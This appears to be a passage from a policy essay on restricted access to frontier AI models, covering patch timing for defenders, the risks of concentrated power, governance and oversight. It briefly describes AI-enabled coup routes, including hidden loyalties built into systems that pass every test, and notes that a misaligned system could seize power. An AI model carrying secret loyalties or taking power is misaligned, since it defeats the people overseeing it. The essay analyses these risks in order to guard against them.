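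He is right that restricting one model can't stop the trend. But a firm doesn't need a global agreement to repair its own software. Mosk's study of the Project Glasswing firms suggests that defenders can use a few months well, since those firms disclosed far more flaws and attackers exploited a smaller share of them. Restrictions should let defenders have the model while attackers don't. The June order failed this test because it also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks.

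### What defenders can do in that time

AI has made finding flaws much faster, but defenders still have to write repairs and install them on the affected machines. Writing a repair for a serious flaw in open-source software takes two weeks on average, according to Anthropic's May update. Installing it everywhere is usually the slowest step. Flaws that attackers are known to exploit take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

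Suppose that machines receive a repair at a steady rate and that half of them have it after 87 days. The share still exposed t days after the repair comes out is then

2^(−t/87).

If the repair takes two weeks to write, a six-month head start (182 days) leaves 168 days to install it. The table shows how many machines would still be exposed when attackers get a comparable model.

| | Six-month head start | Twelve-month head start |
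|---|---|---|
| Maintainer hears of the flaw at once | 26% | 6% |
| Maintainer hears of it after 90 days | 54% | 13% |
| Hears at once, and machines get the repair twice as fast | 7% | under 1% |

Installing fixes twice as fast helps about as much as doubling the head start, and users and software makers can speed up installation without anyone's permission. Waiting 90 days for someone to check and report a flaw wastes half of a six-month head start. The backlog of unreported findings in Project Glasswing therefore matters even if every finding is correct.

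The estimate is probably optimistic. People have the strongest reason to hurry when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, so other fixes are likely to spread more slowly, and some machines never get them.

Repairs that spread slowly can also help attackers before the head start is over, because attackers can use a published repair to locate the flaw while many machines are still exposed. At the rate assumed here, 95% of machines would still be exposed after a week and about 70% after 45 days, roughly when finders by convention publish the details. If attackers would never have found the flaw themselves, a repair that few people install can do more harm than good. As models improve, fewer flaws will stay hidden.

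The evidence conflicts on how quickly attackers move. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In Heaton's data, only about 23% of the flaws on the government list joined it within a week of publication, and 47% took more than a year. Part of the difference may be because a flaw joins that list only after someone has confirmed an attack, which can be long after the first one. Both findings give defenders reason to install new repairs quickly and to install older ones they missed.

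They can't install every repair at once, so the order matters. Attackers concentrate on a small share of flaws, and *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) recommends ranking repairs by how likely an attack is, how exposed the system is and how far the damage could spread. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 repairs waiting and time for 100, and attackers will use ten of the flaws. In random order, it would fix one of those ten on average. If a ranking placed eight of them in the first 100, it would fix eight. Such rankings rely on past attacks, though, and may become less accurate if AI makes it worthwhile to exploit flaws that used to take too much work.

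Defenders can protect systems without repairing flaws. Anthropic advises them to use safer default settings, require a second proof of identity at login and keep detailed logs that help staff detect an intruder. These measures also work against flaws that nobody has found yet. If a hospital's old scanner no longer receives updates, giving the manufacturer early access to the model won't get the scanner repaired, but the hospital can disconnect it from the internet.

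## Does restricting access give too much power to those who keep it?

During a head start, only the few organisations that hold a restricted model can use it. If its answers are valuable enough to be dangerous when many people can get them, they also give those organisations a large advantage. If only one company could use the model to find better drugs, it would take its rivals' customers. A government that had sole use of the model to break codes, plan campaigns and write persuasive propaganda could use it to stay in office.

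In a 2012 article, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that the first group to own a powerful oracle could ask it how to get rich or defeat rivals, while nobody else could ask it how to stop that group. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that an oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of part of the book for an online reading group, includes his point that people may misuse an oracle even if it works as intended.

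Clay Farris Naff, a writer in the reading group, commented that people with a dictator's character are far from rare and that institutions normally restrain them. He saw this as a reason to build systems that can refuse some of their owners' commands.

### How exclusive access could help a small group seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out a modern version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, because soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running. Very capable AI could remove that obstacle in three ways:

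- **Open loyalty.** A political or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company builds a hidden loyalty into systems that pass every test, and an army later puts them to use.
- **Exclusive access.** A few insiders at a company or in a government keep the best abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking for themselves.

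Only the third depends directly on restricting access, but restrictions also make a secret loyalty harder to find because fewer outsiders can examine the model.

An oracle would help a coup less than an agent would, because a general with an excellent plan still needs soldiers to carry it out. A general with obedient armed drones may not need soldiers, but would have to trust the drones. If nobody is left who could overrule them, a misaligned system could take power for itself.

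The holder's lead might also grow. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines the documents Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. He describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If the best model is also the best tool for building the next one, a lead of a few months could grow to years. So far it has not, since most estimates still put open models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

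*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Davidson and colleagues have a good explanation of how it becomes harmful, because replacing soldiers and officials with AI removes the people who could refuse orders. It is harder to explain why correction would fail, because courts, voters, rival companies and other states would all have to fail, and several developers now have models of similar strength. Other states might sabotage a project that threatened to give one country a monopoly, though that could start a war.

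Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Most of these measures are compatible with restricted access, but sharing the strongest systems would give more people dangerous abilities.

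### One holder or a million users

The case against sharing is that some disasters need only one culprit. A thief who misuses a model can rob only so many accounts, but a single person who releases an engineered virus could start an epidemic. If each of n users has an independent yearly chance q of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

As an invented example, let q be one in 10 million.

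| Users | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 63% |

Suppose that a single holder has a chance r of 2% a year of abusing its power disastrously. Sharing access is then safer than keeping it exclusive only if there are fewer than about 200,000 users. If q were one in a billion, the break-even point would be about 20 million users. Nobody can measure q or r well enough to tell whether sharing a real model would be safer.

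The comparison also treats the two disasters as equally bad. If an abuse of power did ten times as much damage as a disaster caused by a user, the two risks would have equal expected harm at about 2 million users. People who fear a permanent dictatorship will choose a higher multiple than people who fear a pandemic.

The users' chances are not independent either. Suppose that safeguards hold completely in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year someone publishes a way around them and q rises to one in 100,000. With 10 million users, the average is still one disaster a year. The chance of any disaster in a given year falls from 63% to 1%, but there would be about 100 disasters in the bad year, and a society that could survive one at a time might not survive that many.

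The values of q and r are not fixed either. Users with a strong model can defend themselves against each other and against the holder, so r should fall as more people gain access. The single holder is also an organisation with many employees, any of whom could misuse the model, and someone may steal it. Exclusive access therefore leaves some of the risk it is meant to remove.

Wide access doesn't make people equally powerful, because someone with 1,000 times as much computing power can run 1,000 times as many copies of the same model. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant warned that established companies could squeeze out new laboratories by controlling computing power and distribution. Publishing a model's weights would not change who controls either.

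### Who went without in 2026

Central bankers complained about unequal access two weeks after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's Bundesbank, wanted to prevent misuse but said that "all relevant institutions should have access", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). He argued that leaving some out would distort competition. Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, urged the European Commission and European governments to press Anthropic or the Trump administration for access. it-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that only a handful of American banks had the model at the time, and that the Bundesbank feared European banks would be defenceless against a new kind of cyberattack.

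"Defenceless" is probably too strong, since European banks also get the repairs that partners make to shared software. But an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody else has a reason to look for. Mosk found that attackers exploited a smaller share of the partners' flaws than of Chinese firms' flaws, which gives the complaint some support. Nagel's request was also modest, since adding several hundred supervised banks to a list would create far less risk of misuse than opening the model to the public.

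Anthropic extended the programme to more countries in June, but in the same month the American order against foreign nationals cut off the company's two newest models. For customers abroad, several developers in one country may amount to a single holder, because that country's government can give orders to all of them. A European bank can protect itself against one company's decision by buying from two American developers, but this doesn't protect it against a government order to both.

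Countries without large AI companies or data centres depend on others even more. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered the global south "incredibly vulnerable", because richer countries can build systems that let them respond much faster to events. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), on human rights in the European Union, warns that unequal access to computing power can also weaken the freedom of science and deepen economic inequality. A university that can't run or rent the strongest models has to leave some research to the companies that can, including research on those companies' own models.

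The same study finds concentrated power most troubling when the people it affects can't understand a decision, negotiate terms, change provider or obtain a review. A hospital that lost Fable 5 in June could switch to another developer's model, but it couldn't learn the government's detailed reasons or appeal. These points are mostly arguments and warnings, and the Bundesbank officials did not quantify what European banks had lost.

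### Sharing control without opening the model

An organization that restricts access to a model can still give others some control over it. The simplest way is to commit in advance to limits on what its own staff may ask the model to do. For example, a developer could train its model to refuse to help rig an election, whoever gives the order. This protects against an insider acting alone and against a gradual slide into abuse. It protects less against the organization's leaders, who can order a version without the refusals unless changing the model also requires the consent of people they don't control.

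Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed in 2012 that the owners of an oracle publish their questions in advance and require a supermajority vote to approve them. Suppose a panel has nine members and at least six must approve each question. Each member, independently of the others, has a 10% chance of supporting an abusive question and a 90% chance of supporting a legitimate one. The panel then approves about one abusive question in 15,600 and more than 99% of legitimate ones. A single gatekeeper with the same judgement would approve one abusive question in ten. Requiring all nine members to agree would block even more abusive questions, but it would also block about 61% of legitimate ones.

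Those figures hold only if the members vote independently. If one leader appoints all nine and they vote alike, the panel is no better than the single gatekeeper. A vote also protects only those the voters represent. Nine Americans might agree to ask how to break the codes of a foreign bank, which would have no say in the decision.

Publishing questions gives outsiders time to object, but some questions are dangerous to publish. Asking in public whether a particular change would let a virus evade vaccines draws attention to that possibility. The proposal also suited an imagined machine that would answer a few momentous questions. People can't vote on each of the millions of requests a model now handles every day, so they would have to vote on categories of questions, and someone would have to decide which category each request belonged to.

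Outside auditors can examine requests afterwards, which discourages abuse but can't undo a plan that has already succeeded. If insiders use 200 requests to plan an abuse and auditors read a random 1% of all requests, the auditors have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of reading at least one of the 200. They must still recognise it as part of an abuse, and they won't see any requests that insiders keep out of the records. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will unilaterally accept "embedded evaluators", which could make requests harder to hide.

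Having several independent holders protects against a monopoly, because each can detect and resist abuse by the others. It also means that more holders might attempt an abuse. If each of three holders had a 2% chance of attempting one in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be 5.9%. Three holders would then be safer than one only if the others stopped about two-thirds of the attempts that a lone holder would get away with. They may do so in computer security, where each can repair its own systems, but less reliably in biology, where having a dangerous virus does not help one holder protect people from another who has it.

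A holder can also share a model's benefits without giving others access to it. Anthropic already does this with its Mythos 5 background scans. A government could also tax the profits from a restricted model and spend the money on hospitals that don't have access. Sharing the benefits reduces inequality without adding many potential attackers, but the holder still decides which problems the model works on, so a hospital in a poor country may receive a drug for a disease common in rich countries.

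### Who oversees the holders?

Anthropic's control structure is one of the few checks on a leading developer that outsiders can read about in detail. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose directors. Anthropic says the trust has five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, and that its rules are designed to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trustees are meant to balance the public's interests against those of the shareholders.

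*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the trust fits into the structure that Anthropic filed in October. The company has five classes of common stock but offered only one to the public, and public shareholders have almost no control. The trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which they can do without losing that vote.

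This arrangement protects the company from investors who might demand a faster or wider release. The founders also can't simply fill the board with their own candidates. But in June, before the public filing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. Under the October filing, the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust therefore restrains the founders much less when they have their employees' support. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

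He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Choosing directors is a slow way to control what staff ask a model in a given week. It also doesn't give a say to the European banks that wanted access. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that customers can't get a say by buying shares or paying for a subscription, because decisions about access and acceptable use stay largely with the same small group.

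OpenAI's arrangement may be no more permanent. In October 2025, an agreement with state attorneys general set conditions on the company's structure. If that structure made OpenAI's shares hard to sell, an expert quoted by Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask to change the agreement.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), on the balance of power between AI systems, companies, states and people, proposes independent oversight bodies that could subpoena documents. Their authority would not depend on a company's own charter. Such a body could have asked Anthropic why a particular bank was not on its list. It could also have asked the government for the evidence behind the June order, if the law let it question officials as well as companies. The paper also proposes publicly owned AI infrastructure, so that states and citizens would not depend entirely on private developers. That would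 help a university that can't afford the strongest models, but it would also give a government its own powerful system, and officials are among those Davidson and colleagues fear might stage a coup.
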